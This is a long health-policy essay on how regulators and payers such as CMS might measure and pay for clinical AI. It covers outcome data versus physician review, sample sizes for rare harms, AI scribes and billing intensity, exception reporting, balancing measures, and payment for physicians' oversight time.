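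The Food and Drug Administration is considering something similar for medical devices that use generative AI. In an August 2026 discussion paper, it suggested judging these devices by how independently they act and how much harm a wrong output could do. Developers would first test a device on extensive benchmarks and then confirm its performance in clinics. Stephanie Carlton, the deputy administrator of CMS and its chief clinical AI officer, compared the benchmarks to a medical degree and the clinical testing to a residency, according to Fierce Healthcare's *At CTA event, federal officials outline AI ambitions as clinicians debate risks*.

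The best argument for relying on outcomes is that one version of a program can treat 100,000 people by the same rules, so its results can be much stronger evidence of how well it performs than any one doctor's results. Senior doctors judge residents largely by watching them handle cases, because one resident treats too few patients for death rates to mean much.

Carlton wants to collect only the data needed to check that the technology works, does no harm and improves on current care. "We don't want to build a whole quality industrial complex around reporting," she said. That aim is sensible because clinicians already spend a lot of time on reporting, but a small set of measures can miss harms that nobody thought to include. CMS can track some harms without more reporting by using insurance claims, which already record hospital stays and broken bones.

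At the same event, Laura Adams, a senior adviser at the National Academy of Medicine, argued against having a clinician review every AI decision. She said such review could cause needless delay where AI has already performed well, as in image analysis. In her view, the aim should be to learn when a clinician's involvement improves outcomes and when it reduces the AI's benefits. John Whyte of the American Medical Association wanted AI to meet the same standards of evidence as other treatments, for both safety and patient outcomes. He added that care continues over time and often involves more than isolated tasks.

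Adams and Whyte disagree less than it may seem, because both would let evidence decide. Jesse Ehrenfeld, a former president of the association who now works for the clinical AI company Aidoc, raised a harder objection. He described patients who come in for a refill with a new tremor, a sign that the refill may not be safe that day. Another speaker replied that future AI will detect such signs. Until then, an AI could miss the tremor and still have excellent average results.

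"Better than today" therefore needs a more exact meaning. Imagine that 20 in every 1,000 patients now come to harm. An AI lowers the rate to 10 per 1,000 among the nine in ten patients who are fairly robust, but raises it to 60 among the one in ten who are frail:

overall rate = 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 60 = 15 per 1,000

The AI is a quarter safer than today's care on average but three times as dangerous for frail patients. A regulator who looks only at the average would give it more autonomy, including over the frail patients it harms. If CMS reported outcomes for frail patients separately, it could extend the AI's autonomy for everyone else and keep physicians involved in frail patients' care.

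### What outcomes reveal that case review misses

A physician who reviews cases can correct only the errors he or she recognises, and many differences between good and slightly better care never look like errors. For example, one version of the blood pressure software might wait two weeks after a high reading before proposing a higher dose, and another might wait four. A physician would probably find either wait reasonable. If 63% of patients reach their target with the shorter wait and 60% with the longer one, the shorter wait would control blood pressure in 3,000 more people out of every 100,000. A trial with about 4,100 patients in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

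Outcome data also include patients for whom the software did nothing. If the software stops receiving a man's readings, it won't propose a dose change for him, and a physician who reviews only the proposed changes won't see that his systolic pressure has been 165 for months. He still lowers the share of patients whose blood pressure is controlled.

Outcome data are also less affected than reviewers' ratings by how persuasive an answer is. A well-argued answer with a citation can persuade a physician to accept a mistake, but it doesn't change how many patients have strokes. In the Kenyan trial, reviewers rated treatment plans clearly better with the AI, but the trial could not establish that fewer treatments failed. The JAMA essay relies largely on such ratings to argue for leaving the physician out, and good patient outcomes would strengthen its case considerably.

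### From accurate models to better outcomes

Research on clinical AI has mostly measured whether a model gives the right answer. In *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI*, Hekler and Buettner (2026) cite an analysis of 521 AI devices authorised by the Food and Drug Administration, only 22 of which had been tested in a randomised trial. They partly blame academic incentives, because a study in which AI outperforms physicians is quicker to publish and gets more attention than a study of how the two work together in several hospitals. They also cite Google's eye-screening system, which was highly accurate in testing but had problems with image quality, internet connections and clinic routines.

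*Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* (Fosset, Pensier and colleagues, 2026) separates a model's technical performance from its effect on patients. Patients can stop benefiting from a model that is still just as accurate if clinicians gradually stop acting on its alerts. A hospital that monitors only accuracy would miss this. It would also overreact when a model becomes less accurate but harms no one because clinicians have learned which of its predictions to ignore.

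A model can even look less accurate because its alerts helped patients. Suppose a model flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would go into septic shock without early treatment. Doctors treat all 100, and only 20 go into shock. The share of alerts followed by shock drops from 40% to 20% because the alerts led to early treatment. Fosset and colleagues warn that if developers then retrain the model on these records, it may learn to rate such patients as low risk.

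Fosset and colleagues recommend that hospitals track deaths, length of stay and harmful events after introducing an AI. This tracking has no comparison group, so it can't establish whether the AI caused a change. It can serve as a warning, but the warning comes rather late for outcomes that take a long time to appear. Fosset and colleagues therefore want hospitals to agree in advance which warnings should lead to a formal study. They also point out that a conventional trial often takes years, by which time the developer may have replaced the model.

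### A score for choosing what to measure

A hospital can't measure everything about every AI it uses. In *A testable framework linking diagnostic AI contribution to outcome measurement*, Kirchhoff, Berns and colleagues (2026) propose using the Diagnostic AI Contribution Score to choose what to measure. They first developed the score for pricing and reimbursement. Staff rate each use of an AI from 1 to 5 on four inputs: how complex and varied the data are, how complex and severe the disease is, how complex the clinical question is, and how much the AI is involved.

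Staff do not add the ratings together. Each rating of 4 or 5 leads to its own requirements:

| Input rated 4 or 5 | What the hospital should measure or prepare |
|---|---|
| Disease | Patient outcomes and safety, adjusted for risk, with plans for escalating a case and for working without the AI |
| AI involvement | Overrides, escalations, software versions and changes in performance, with criteria for withdrawing the AI |
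| Data | Where the data came from, what is missing and whether clinicians actually saw the output |
| Clinical question | Steps on the way to a diagnosis, such as the number of tests that added little |

The hospital then chooses a limited set of measures from six areas: clinical outcomes, operations and resources, costs, patient and clinician experience, learning and governance, and equity. For each measure, it must define which patients are eligible, what counts as using the AI, what the clinician did in response, and how long to wait for the outcome.

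Kirchhoff and colleagues rate early sepsis detection at 4 for data, 5 for disease, 3 for the question and 4 for AI involvement. A hospital would therefore track measures such as patient safety, alert burden and override patterns. It would interpret mortality data cautiously, because many factors besides the alert affect whether a patient with sepsis survives.

Software that adjusts blood pressure drugs by itself might get 2 for data, 3 for disease, 2 for the question and 5 for AI involvement. (These ratings are hypothetical, and the score is meant mainly for diagnostic AI.) Only the last rating is high enough to trigger a requirement, which is that the hospital track overrides and software versions. The rule would not require the hospital to count falls unless staff rated the disease at 4 or the hospital lowered the trigger to 3, which Kirchhoff and colleagues suggest for early pilots. A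 one-point difference in somebody's judgement could therefore determine whether the hospital has to count falls, the harm most likely to affect the 78-year-old woman.

The framework covers clinical judgement in several places. Hospitals should compare overrides by specialty and seniority, because a senior doctor who rejects most alerts and a junior one who accepts most may have different problems. They can have doctors list their own diagnoses before seeing the AI's, to check whether the AI narrows their thinking. In teaching hospitals, doctors could regularly review cases without the AI to keep up their skills. These measures are useful, but they treat judgement mainly as something that affects the AI's performance. The framework has no separate measure of whether a physician was right to depart from a target.

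Care coordination is not among the six areas, but it comes in indirectly, for example when a hospital checks how well it has linked data from different systems, or counts readmissions. A hospital could use its logs to see that its doctors accepted a sepsis alert and what happened next, but one company records Frank's new drug, another records his exercises and his physician records his falls. Each organisation could follow the framework carefully without noticing that the drug, the exercises and the falls don't fit together.

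Kirchhoff and colleagues say they have not validated the score or its triggers. Two of them rated four example uses and settled their differences by discussion, which is too little to show whether other people would give the same ratings. They want future studies to test this and to compare the score with simpler rules, such as looking only at how severe the disease is. They also warn against tying payment to outcomes unless the outcomes can be attributed to the AI, audited and protected from gaming. Those conditions would be hard for a programme like ACCESS to meet. Two of the researchers disclose a conflict of interest because they work for a company that develops diagnostic decision-support software.

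### Who produced the result

A patient's outcome depends on the AI, the clinicians and the patient. This is a particular problem for the plan to grant the AI autonomy in stages, because the early outcomes come from patients whose physicians were still checking the AI.

Consider two programs with the same record of harm:

| | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful proposals per 1,000 patients | 10 | 2 |
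| Harmful proposals that physicians stop | 8 | 0 |
| Patients harmed with review | 2 | 2 |
| Patients harmed without review | 10 | 2 |

Programs A and B have identical outcome data, but removing the physicians would multiply the harm from program A by five and leave the harm from program B unchanged. To tell the programs apart, someone has to examine what each proposed and judge which overrides prevented harm, or randomly assign some patients to less review. ACCESS organisations submit patients' readings and questionnaire scores, which don't record the proposals that a physician stopped.

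The software's effect may also depend on what other care patients receive. Suppose 40% of patients reach their targets with ordinary care, 45% with software added, 45% with nurse calls added, and 60% with both. The software then adds 5 percentage points without the nurse calls and 15 with them. A trial comparing the whole package with ordinary care would find a gain of 20 points. A company might credit its software for all of that gain and lay off the nurses, which would lose 15 of the 20 points.

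Some of the improvement would have happened anyway. People tend to join a blood pressure programme when their readings are unusually high, and unusual readings tend to move back towards the average. If eligible patients average 140 and about 70% of the variation in their starting values reflects lasting differences between them, a group that starts at 160 should average

140 + 0.7 × (160 − 140) = 154

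at a later check without any treatment. ACCESS reduces this effect by averaging several readings for the baseline, but a six-point head start still helps towards its 15-point target. A randomised comparison group removes the problem for any outcome that the evaluator can measure in both groups.

Frank's case shows how coordination can also distort credit for outcomes. If he tells his family physician about his dizziness and she persuades the diabetes company to stop the new drug, he may avoid a broken hip. The company's data would then show a missed blood pressure target but no serious harm. The software that proposed the drug would look safer than it was because someone outside the company had corrected it.

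### How many patients it takes to find a rare harm

A company that has treated 3,000 patients without a serious injury has less evidence of safety than it may seem. If the true risk is p for each patient and the patients are independent, the chance of seeing no injuries at all is

(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰

If the risk of an event is 1 in 1,000, the chance of seeing no events in 3,000 patients is about 5%. So when none occur in 3,000 patients, the usual 95% upper limit on the risk is about 1 in 1,000. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of patients.

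If none of the first 250 requests for one group of medicines in the Utah pilot led to harm, the risk could still be as high as about 1 in 83. If the next 1,000 requests also led to no harm, that upper limit would fall to about 1 in 400. Doctronic's AI had completed fewer than 600 requests by September 2026, and even if none of them led to harm, the risk could still be 1 in 200. The risk of a refill is probably much lower than that, but the evidence comes from what doctors already know about refills rather than from the number of cases in the pilot.

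The rule also assumes that somebody reports every injury. If half of them go unreported, 3,000 patients provide only as much information as 1,500 would, and the limit doubles to 1 in 500. A company might never hear about a fall if the patient went to hospital and stopped using the app.

Detecting an increase in a harm that already occurs is harder still. For two equal groups, the number needed in each is approximately

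n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the risks in the two groups. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. If the AI raises the risk from 1 to 2 per 1,000, each group needs about 23,500 patients. For a rise from 1% to 2%, each group needs about 2,300.

A company with 1,500 patients could double the number of serious injuries without anyone being able to show it from the company's own figures. CMS could pool data from all its ACCESS organisations, which would help a great deal if they used similar software. But if one company's software is dangerous and the others' is safe, pooling would make the harm harder to detect.

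When a fault's cause is visible in a single record, case review can reveal it without data from thousands of patients, but only if a physician comes across that record. For example, a physician who reads the 78-year-old woman's chat and then sees that the software proposed a higher dose can tell that the software ignores reported falls.

### Benefits that take years to appear

Blood pressure can drop within weeks of a change in treatment, whereas the strokes that this drop prevents would have happened over many years. Blood pressure is a useful measure because it changes early and a trial can detect the change with few patients. If readings typically vary between patients by about 15 points, a trial needs only about 140 people in each group to detect an average difference of 5 points.

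An effect on strokes takes much longer to detect. If 1% of patients have a stroke each year and the software lowers this by a quarter, to 0.75%, a one-year trial would need about 21,800 patients in each group. A four-year trial would need about 5,300 in each group if the benefit was the same every year. By the end of that trial, the company would probably have replaced the software several times, and CMS would have to decide whether the evidence still applied.

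The side effects come sooner than the benefits. The woman could faint the week after her dose goes up, while any stroke that the higher dose prevented might have been five years away. Comparing serious events after three months could therefore make a good treatment look bad, and comparing readings could make a dangerous one look good. A payer that wants quick results has to rely on the readings and should also count early harms such as falls.

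### When AI extracts the measure

Hospitals pay staff to read records and work out whether a patient's care met a measure. A language model could do this much faster. *Large Language Models for More Efficient Reporting of Hospital Quality Measures* (Boussina et al., 2024) tested one on 100 sepsis cases that the University of California San Diego had already reported to CMS under SEP-1. The model agreed with the hospital's staff in 90 cases. Experts examined the other ten and found that the staff had been wrong in four. If the model was wrong in the remaining six, and both were right whenever they agreed, the model got 94 cases right and the staff got 96.

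That is close enough to be very useful, particularly since newer models are stronger. If staff review 240 SEP-1 cases a year, the most the rule requires, and half of them meet the measure, the yearly rate has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points. A hospital that used a model to check 2,000 cases would reduce the margin to about 2 points and could give doctors the results within days.

But checking more cases reduces only random error. If a model wrongly passes one in ten failures, measured compliance will be about 55% when the true figure is 50%, whether the model checks 240 records or 2,000. Staff can make consistent mistakes too, so hospitals would need people to recheck a random sample whichever method they used.

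Accuracy claims for billing codes need the same care. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) repeats one software developer's figure of more than 95% accuracy at a five-hospital health system, where the emergency departments also cut their yearly coding costs by more than $1 million. But a code can match the note even when the note is wrong. If an AI scribe writes that the doctor discussed the risk of falling, and another program uses that sentence to count the patient as screened, the extraction is accurate even if the discussion never happened.

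### What AI scribes do to billing

Billing provides the best evidence so far on how AI changes the record, because insurers and hospitals both watch it closely. *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity* (Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues, 2026) studied 1.2 million outpatient visits at the University of California San Francisco between 2023 and early 2025. It compared 698 physicians who adopted an AI scribe with 867 who did not, before and after adoption. The study counted relative value units, the points that Medicare uses to price each service.

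Physicians who adopted a scribe saw 0.80 more patients a week and billed 1.81 more units, worth $3,044 a year per physician at Medicare's 2025 rates. Insurers did not reject a larger share of their claims. If a visit averages two units, the 0.80 extra visits would account for 1.6 of the additional 1.81 units. The physicians chose whether to use a scribe, so the scribe may not have caused the whole increase. Holmgren and colleagues also could not tell more accurate coding from upcoding, which means billing for more than the care justified.

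Dai, Kvedar and Polsky (2025), in *Policy brief*, collected several reports of larger changes at individual health systems. Per visit, Riverside Health in Virginia recorded 14% more of the diagnoses that raise payments for sicker patients, and Texas Oncology's average number of documented diagnoses rose from 3.0 to 4.1. The Riverside figure comes from the company that supplied its scribe. Dai and colleagues note that busy doctors often leave out long-standing conditions, so more diagnoses don't necessarily mean upcoding.

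*Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing Warrants Examination*, from the health data company Trilliant Health, describes a shift towards higher-paid visit codes at six large health systems between 2018 and 2024. In TechTarget's *How AI scribes are shifting coding intensity reimbursement*, a Trilliant researcher named Oakes suggested that doctors had probably been billing too little before, because their notes were incomplete or they feared prosecution for false claims. AI scribes also record exactly how long a visit lasted, which can justify a higher code. But the scribes can't account for all of the shift, because the period began years before they became common and includes a 2021 change in the rules for coding office visits.

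HFMA's *Payer study* (2026) reports that an analysis of claims from Blue Cross Blue Shield plans linked AI-enabled coding to $2.3 billion in extra spending over three years. Open Minds' *BCBS Analysis Finds AI-Driven Coding Linked To $663 Million* reports that about $663 million of this was for hospital stays in plans with roughly 62 million members, or about $11 per member over the three years. Dashevsky (2026) mentions an estimate of $22 million for maternity admissions alone. In its *Fact Sheet* (2026), the American Hospital Association said that claims that AI had raised coding intensity were unsubstantiated and pointed to other causes, including the ageing of patients.

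Insurers and providers both have money at stake, yet those in a working group of the Peterson institute agreed that coding intensity had increased, particularly in 2025 as scribes spread, according to Axios. Mehmet Oz, who runs CMS, expects AI to "turbocharge" billing and raise costs before it saves money (Hughes, 2026, *AI will inflate healthcare costs before lowering them, Oz says*). Some insurers have responded by automatically reducing payments. In October 2025, Cigna began paying many claims for complex visits at one level lower unless the notes clearly supported the higher level, according to Dai and colleagues.

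Clinicians' comments suggest that they value scribes for more than speed. Several clinicians quoted in *An Evaluation of AI‐Generated Clinical Notes in the OpenNotes Era* said that scribes did not help them see more patients. They saw the benefit more in complete notes and the wording that insurers require.

### How better notes can pass for better care

A more detailed note can raise the payment for a visit from level 3 to level 5 although the care stays the same, as DHI, a digital health publication, explains. The same thing can happen to a quality measure. Take a clinic whose doctors ask 80 of every 100 older patients about falls but write it down for only three quarters of them, so its measured rate is 60%. The clinic then introduces a scribe that records 95% of these conversations and also wrongly records one for 10% of the patients whom nobody asked:

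measured rate = 0.95 × 80 + 0.10 × 20 = 78%

The clinic appears to have improved by 18 percentage points, though its doctors ask as many patients as before. Most of the change makes the measure more accurate, since the true rate was 80% all along. But a payer that gave a bonus for improvement would be paying for documentation. It would also draw the wrong conclusion if it compared this clinic with one that had no scribe and asked 85% of its patients.

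Risk adjustment can make a hospital's outcomes look better than they are, because fuller notes raise the number of deaths that the model predicts. If an AI scribe raises the prediction from 30 to 36 at a hospital with 30 deaths, the ratio of actual to predicted deaths falls from 1.00 to 0.83, even though the hospital has not become 17% safer. Payers could avoid mistaking fuller notes for safer care by recalculating earlier years with the same level of detail, or by adjusting for when each hospital introduced its scribe.

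Some data are harder for documentation software to change. In ACCESS, the blood pressure cuff transmits its readings directly, and a claim for a broken hip comes from the hospital that treated it. Dai and colleagues suggest comparing a random sample of visit recordings with the signed notes, which would show whether a scribe had added things nobody said.

Better notes can also improve care. If a scribe records the 78-year-old woman's fall, the next doctor who opens her record can take it into account. The clinic's measured rate of asking about falls goes up as soon as the note is signed, but she benefits only if whoever sets her dose reads the note.

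## Designing measures that leave room for clinical judgement

A physician who leaves the 78-year-old woman's dose alone fails the blood pressure measure, even if the decision was a good one. A payer could exclude her from the measure, give her a different target or count harm from overtreatment. It could also share credit among the people who treat her, or pay a physician to spend time on cases like hers. Each option has drawbacks, and organisations can abuse any of them.

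### Exception reporting

England's Quality and Outcomes Framework (QOF) has always allowed exceptions. A family practice could remove a patient from a measure if, for example, the patient could not tolerate the drugs, already took the highest suitable dose, declined treatment or ignored three invitations. The practice went on treating the patient, whose results no longer counted towards that measure.

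Suppose a practice has ten patients with high blood pressure, six of whom have readings below 140/90. Of the other four, one is the woman who fell, and another is a man who has had bad side effects from every drug his doctor has tried. The remaining two just need more treatment.

| What the practice does | Measured rate |
|---|---|
| Reports no exceptions | 6/10 = 60% |
| Reports the two justified exceptions | 6/8 = 75% |
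| Reports all four patients as exceptions | 6/6 = 100% |
| Reports the two justified exceptions and treats the other two successfully | 8/8 = 100% |

QOF payments rise in proportion to the rate between a lower and an upper threshold. If these were 40% and 80%, the practice would earn half the money without exceptions and 88% of it with the two justified ones. It would earn all of it if, instead of excepting the woman and the man, it forced their blood pressure below 140/90, because its rate would then be 8/10, or 80%. Exceptions therefore reduce the pressure to overtreat but don't quite remove it. They also tempt practices to cheat, because excluding the two undertreated patients in the table raises the rate as much as treating them does.

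English practices mostly resisted this temptation. Doran, Fullwood and colleagues (2008) studied 8,105 practices in 2005–06 and found a median exception rate of 5.3%. Practices excluded patients more often from measures of treatment and blood pressure control than from simple checks, as one would expect if they were using clinical judgement. However, the recorded characteristics of practices and their patients explained less than 3% of the variation in rates, and local habit may explain much of the rest.

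Some practices probably gamed the rule. In the scheme's first year, about 1% excluded more than 15% of their patients. Gravelle, Sutton and Ma (2010) found signs that Scottish practices excluded more patients when they had more money to gain. Kontopantelis and colleagues (2016) found that excluded patients were more likely to die within a year. That may only mean that practices excluded the sickest people, but a practice also has no financial reason to check on someone it has excluded.

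In 2019, NHS England replaced exceptions with "personalised care adjustments". Practices now record one of five reasons for each adjustment: the care is unsuitable, the patient declined it, the patient did not respond to invitations, the service is unavailable, or the patient is newly diagnosed or registered. They need to send only two invitations instead of three. Separate reasons make the data more useful to an auditor. A practice with many unanswered invitations may need a better way to reach people, whereas one that finds treatment unsuitable for a quarter of its patients should have to explain why.

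Exceptions cost little and take little time to record. Doran and colleagues estimated that they accounted for about 1.5% of the cost of the English scheme. Recording one might take a doctor three minutes, so a clinic with 460 eligible patients and a 5% exception rate would need just over an hour a year to record all 23.

ACCESS could allow exceptions in the same way. An organisation with 45 successes among 100 patients now earns 90% of the full payment. With ten justified exceptions, its success rate would be 45/90, or 50%, and it would earn the full payment. But AI would make exceptions easier to abuse than they were in England in 2005, because software can search the records of all patients who missed their targets for plausible reasons to exclude them, then draft the exceptions for a physician to sign. CMS would need to audit a sample of exceptions, and could require physicians to record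 each one when they make the clinical decision instead of at the end of the year.

### Targets that suit the patient

A payer can give frail patients wider targets instead of excluding them. The QOF has done this since 2019. It set a blood pressure limit of 140/90 for people under 80 and 150/90 for those aged 80 or over. For people with diabetes, it set an HbA1c limit of 7.5%, or 9% for those with moderate or severe frailty. Frank, the 79-year-old with diabetes who has fallen twice, might qualify for the 9% limit in England, while his target under ACCESS is to finish below 7.5% or improve by a full point. The woman who fell is two years too young for England's wider blood pressure limit, so her doctor would still have to record an adjustment.

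A payer can also give credit for partial improvement. Compare one payer that gives $100 for each patient whose upper reading ends below 140 with another that gives $2 for each point the reading falls, ignoring anything below 130:

| Patient | Reading at start and end | Payment with the cut-off | Payment with the sliding scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man with very high blood pressure | 200, then 145 | $0 | $110 |
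| Man just above the limit | 141, then 139 | $100 | $4 |
| Woman who fell | 148, then 148 | $0 | $0 |

The sliding scale pays most for the patient who probably gained most. It also puts less pressure on the woman's physician, because lowering her reading to 138 would bring in $20, compared with $100 under the cut-off. An agreed range of 140 to 155 would protect her better, because the payer would count her as a success at 148 and as a failure at 138. ACCESS rewards improvement too, but it uses a cut-off and gives no credit for a 14-point fall from 160.

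Payers can also reward the right response to a high reading, whatever the next reading is. Kerr and colleagues tested such a measure in veterans with diabetes. Patients passed if their blood pressure was controlled, or if it was high and their clinicians had responded appropriately, for example by increasing treatment within 90 days. About 82% of eligible patients passed on their reading, and another 12%, whom a simple cut-off would have counted as failures, passed because of what their clinicians had done.

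Some patients' goals have little to do with a clinical reading. A woman of 78 may care most about walking to the shops without falling. In goal attainment scaling, which dates from the 1960s, the patient and clinician turn such a goal into a score by describing five possible results in advance, from much worse than expected (−2) to much better (+2). In a non-randomised study of 366 older adults with several chronic conditions, Tinetti and colleagues (2019) compared usual care with care built around what each patient most wanted. Clinicians stopped medicines for 52% of patients in the goal-based group and 34% of those in usual care. Patients in the goal-based group also found their treatment less of a burden, but the study doesn't establish that they lived longer or fell less.

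A clinic can still label too many people frail, or agree goals that patients would have reached anyway. A sliding scale gives an organisation a reason to record a high starting value, and it also pays for improvement that happens by chance. If patients enrol at an average of 160 and would fall back to 154 without treatment, the payer spends $12 on each for no benefit.

Setting personal goals with patients is also expensive. A 15-minute conversation with each of 460 patients takes 115 hours, or $17,250 at $150 an hour. Limiting these conversations to the frailest tenth would cut the cost to about $1,725 and still include most of the people for whom a standard target is likely to be wrong.

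### Balancing measures

A balancing measure detects harm caused by pursuing the main measure. If the four-hour antibiotic rule had come with a count of patients who were given antibiotics but turned out to have heart failure, hospitals would have had a reason to wait when the diagnosis was unclear.

The best examples of paired measures are for blood sugar. Since 2023, hospitals that report to CMS have been able to use a matched pair. One measure counts patients whose blood sugar falls dangerously low, below 40 mg/dL, after they receive a diabetes drug, and the other counts days on which blood sugar is far too high. A hospital can't do well on both by keeping everyone's blood sugar high or everyone's low. Health plans already reported how many people had their blood sugar under control. For 2023, the National Committee for Quality Assurance, which writes the measures that most US health plans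 report, added a measure of emergency visits for hypoglycaemia (low blood sugar) among people with diabetes aged 67 or over. No study seems to have isolated the effect of adding the second measure.

No large payment programme appears to have paired a measure of blood pressure control with measures of falls and fainting. Fainting would probably be a more sensitive measure of harm than falls. Across the whole SPRINT trial, 2.3% of patients with the lower blood pressure target had a serious fainting episode, compared with 1.7% of those with the higher target, while falls that caused injury were about equally common in both groups. Older people fall for many reasons, so a small effect of treatment on falls is hard to detect.

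Chance also limits what a payer can do with these numbers. Suppose an organisation has 1,000 patients, and 20 of them would normally need hospital treatment for a fall each year. Chance alone will usually produce a count anywhere from 11 to 29, so a fair penalty could start only at about 30. If the organisation's software raised the true risk by half, it would still have a roughly even chance of avoiding the penalty. Payers would do better to use the count as a reason to examine individual cases, and to penalise only organisations that are far outside the normal range for several years.

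An organisation could improve its score on the balancing measure by avoiding frail patients, which would be worse for those patients than having no measure. Risk adjustment reduces that incentive. If the count came from the organisation's own app, the organisation could also lower it by no longer asking about dizziness. Insurance claims from the hospital that treated the fall are harder to influence, though they miss most dizziness.

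### Continuity, handovers and shared credit

Clinicians can improve their scores on every measure described so far without knowing anything about one another's work. Measures of continuity of care and completed handovers address this problem more directly.

The American Board of Family Medicine's continuity measure for individual physicians counts the patients who score at least 0.7 on the same index on which Frank scored 0.29. Bazemore and colleagues (2018) studied 1.4 million Medicare patients and found that spending was 14% lower among patients of the physicians with the most continuity than among patients of those with the least. The study was observational, so healthier patients may explain part of the gap. The measure also depends on which visits the payer includes. Frank scores 1 if only primary care visits count, and the measure then misses his use of the two technology companies.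 If every visit counts, his use of those companies, which he found online, lowers his physician's result.

Patients can report some of what the index misses. Etz and colleagues (2019) asked hundreds of patients, clinicians and payers what matters in primary care, and reduced their answers to 11 statements that a patient can rate in a few minutes. They include whether the doctor knows the patient as a person and whether the practice coordinates care from different places. In testing, the 11 ratings appeared to measure one underlying quality, so a clinic can reasonably combine them into a single score, which clinicians can report in MIPS. These results support using the questionnaire to measure patients' experience, but nobody has shown that paying for higher scores improves health. A clinic could raise its score by surveying mainly satisfied patients, so someone outside the clinic should choose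 the sample.

For handovers, MIPS measures how often a referring clinician gets a report back from the specialist. A version for ACCESS could count how often the family physician confirmed within a week that she had seen a change to an important drug. In Frank's case, the one person who knew about his falls would then have learned of the second blood pressure drug. Clinics could abuse the measure by confirming changes without thinking about them. AI also makes this easier, because the company's software could send the message and the clinic's software could acknowledge it without a doctor reading anything. An auditor could check whether the clinic's medication list also changed.

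If the physician and the company split one bonus, each has a weaker incentive to earn it, a problem Bengt Holmström analysed in 1982. Suppose a call to the company costs Frank's physician $25 of her time and raises the expected joint bonus by $40. The call is worth making, but if she gets half the bonus, her $20 share leaves her $5 worse off. CMS could solve this by paying each of them the full $40, at twice the cost. It would also have to tie the bonus to an outcome both can influence, such as a year in which Frank's blood pressure stays controlled and he has no emergency visit for a fall.

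From January 2027, CMS's Ambulatory Specialty Model will require specialists in selected regions who treat heart failure or low back pain to accept bonuses and penalties based on quality and cost. Kumar and Kannarkat (2026), in *Containing Chronic Disease Costs With the Ambulatory Specialty Model*, point out that primary care clinicians often adjust heart failure drugs but, unlike cardiologists, have no financial stake in the model. The model also leaves out physical therapists, who often provide the first treatment for back pain. CMS will score each specialist individually, but Kumar and Kannarkat suggest letting practices take part as groups, which would reduce reporting work and suit problems that only the whole practice can fix.

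### Paying for the time that oversight takes

A payer can pay for oversight through a fee for each review, a yearly amount per patient or a salary for protected hours. The $30 fee in ACCESS goes to outside physicians, not to the company's own physician for supervising the software.

Small fees with paperwork attached often go unclaimed. Agarwal, Basu and Landon (2022) studied 34 billing codes that Medicare created for prevention and care coordination, and found that primary care physicians billed the typical code for only 2.3% of eligible patients. They often did the work without billing for it. Paying per review also rewards quantity, so a physician could earn more by approving 60 proposals in an hour than by investigating six.

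Protected time avoids both problems at a modest cost. Four paid hours a week for a physician who supervises 1,500 patients comes to about 200 hours a year, or $30,000 at $150 an hour. That is $20 per patient, compared with $260 for reviewing a weekly proposal for every patient. Divided evenly, the time allows only eight minutes per patient a year, but a physician who gave three-quarters of it to the frailest 150 could spend an hour on each of them. The organisation could still fill those hours with other work, so CMS would have to check how the physician spent them.

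In December 2025, the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which includes CMS, asked the public how it could speed up the use of AI in clinical care. HHS's *Accelerating the Adoption and Use of Artificial Intelligence* invited comments until 23 February 2026, and payment was one of its main subjects.

Radiologists made the clearest case that oversight is work. The American College of Radiology (2026) told HHS that its members often spend extra time checking and interpreting AI output, although people tend to assume that AI saves them time. Medicare usually treats the software as a practice expense or folds it into the fee for the scan. The college did not want a separate billing code for every tool, because there are so many combinations of scan type and body part. It preferred payment linked to measurable value, but that would not necessarily pay for the extra time, because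 a radiologist who spends five minutes confirming that the AI was right has done useful work without changing the patient's result.

ATA Action (2026), the trade organisation of the American Telemedicine Association, wanted to move further from paying for time. It asked for payment that reflects clinical impact, automation and outcomes, and suggested ACCESS as a blueprint beyond chronic disease. It also wanted oversight to depend on how well a system has performed, so that proven software could do more. If payers adopted both ideas, companies would treat physicians' time as a cost to reduce as their results improved. Reducing it could be right for a system whose results hold up without review, but results obtained under review can't establish whether they would.

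Other respondents worried more about what payment would encourage. The American Academy of Family Physicians (2026) argued that fee-for-service payment would produce AI that increases the volume of care, and wanted payment to reward better outcomes and lower costs. The American Medical Informatics Association (2026) said payers should reward demonstrated value, not just adoption, and asked for pilots before broad payment. According to Healthcare Innovation's *What Clinical Groups Told HHS They Need to Accelerate AI Adoption* (2026), the Alliance of Community Health Plans also favoured paying for outcomes and proposed shared savings and performance guarantees, judged by standard measures that could include avoidable care, clinicians' efficiency and fairness between groups of patients.

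In its *Request for Information* (2026), the Society of Hospital Medicine objected that vendors make the profits and insurers get the savings, while clinicians and hospitals pay to install and run the software. The society wanted any time that AI saves to go to bedside care, not to justify lower fees. It also warned against using recordings from AI scribes to judge clinicians or set their pay without safeguards. That warning also applies to oversight, because a physician who knows that a manager will score every override may become less willing to override the AI.

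The Bipartisan Policy Center (2026), a Washington research organisation, gave evidence against relying on new billing codes. Only two AI tools had more than 10,000 claims each among billions of commercial insurance claims from 2018 to mid-2023. The centre thought payment models such as ACCESS might suit AI better and be less likely to raise spending on low-value care. The American Medical Association asked for payment for high-value AI and raised concerns about physicians' liability (*National Advocacy Update*, 2026).

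Most of these groups would accept payment for results, so they disagree mainly about whether those payments will also cover supervision. HHS has not settled the matter. At a public session in June, described in HHS's *Accelerating the Adoption of Clinical AI* (2026), officials said that respondents wanted better coordination within government, help with adoption, and ways to evaluate AI. The session covered regulation and research but not payment. In July, CMS asked the public, "What are the payment implications of including technology in primary care?" *When AI Becomes Part of Medicine*, a commentary by the law firm Epstein Becker Green, asks what will happen to the human in the loop if automation costs less than current staffing.

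### Whether the extra measures are worth the work

CMS designed outcome payment partly so that clinicians would no longer have to document every activity. Each exception, personal target and balancing measure requires some of that documentation again.

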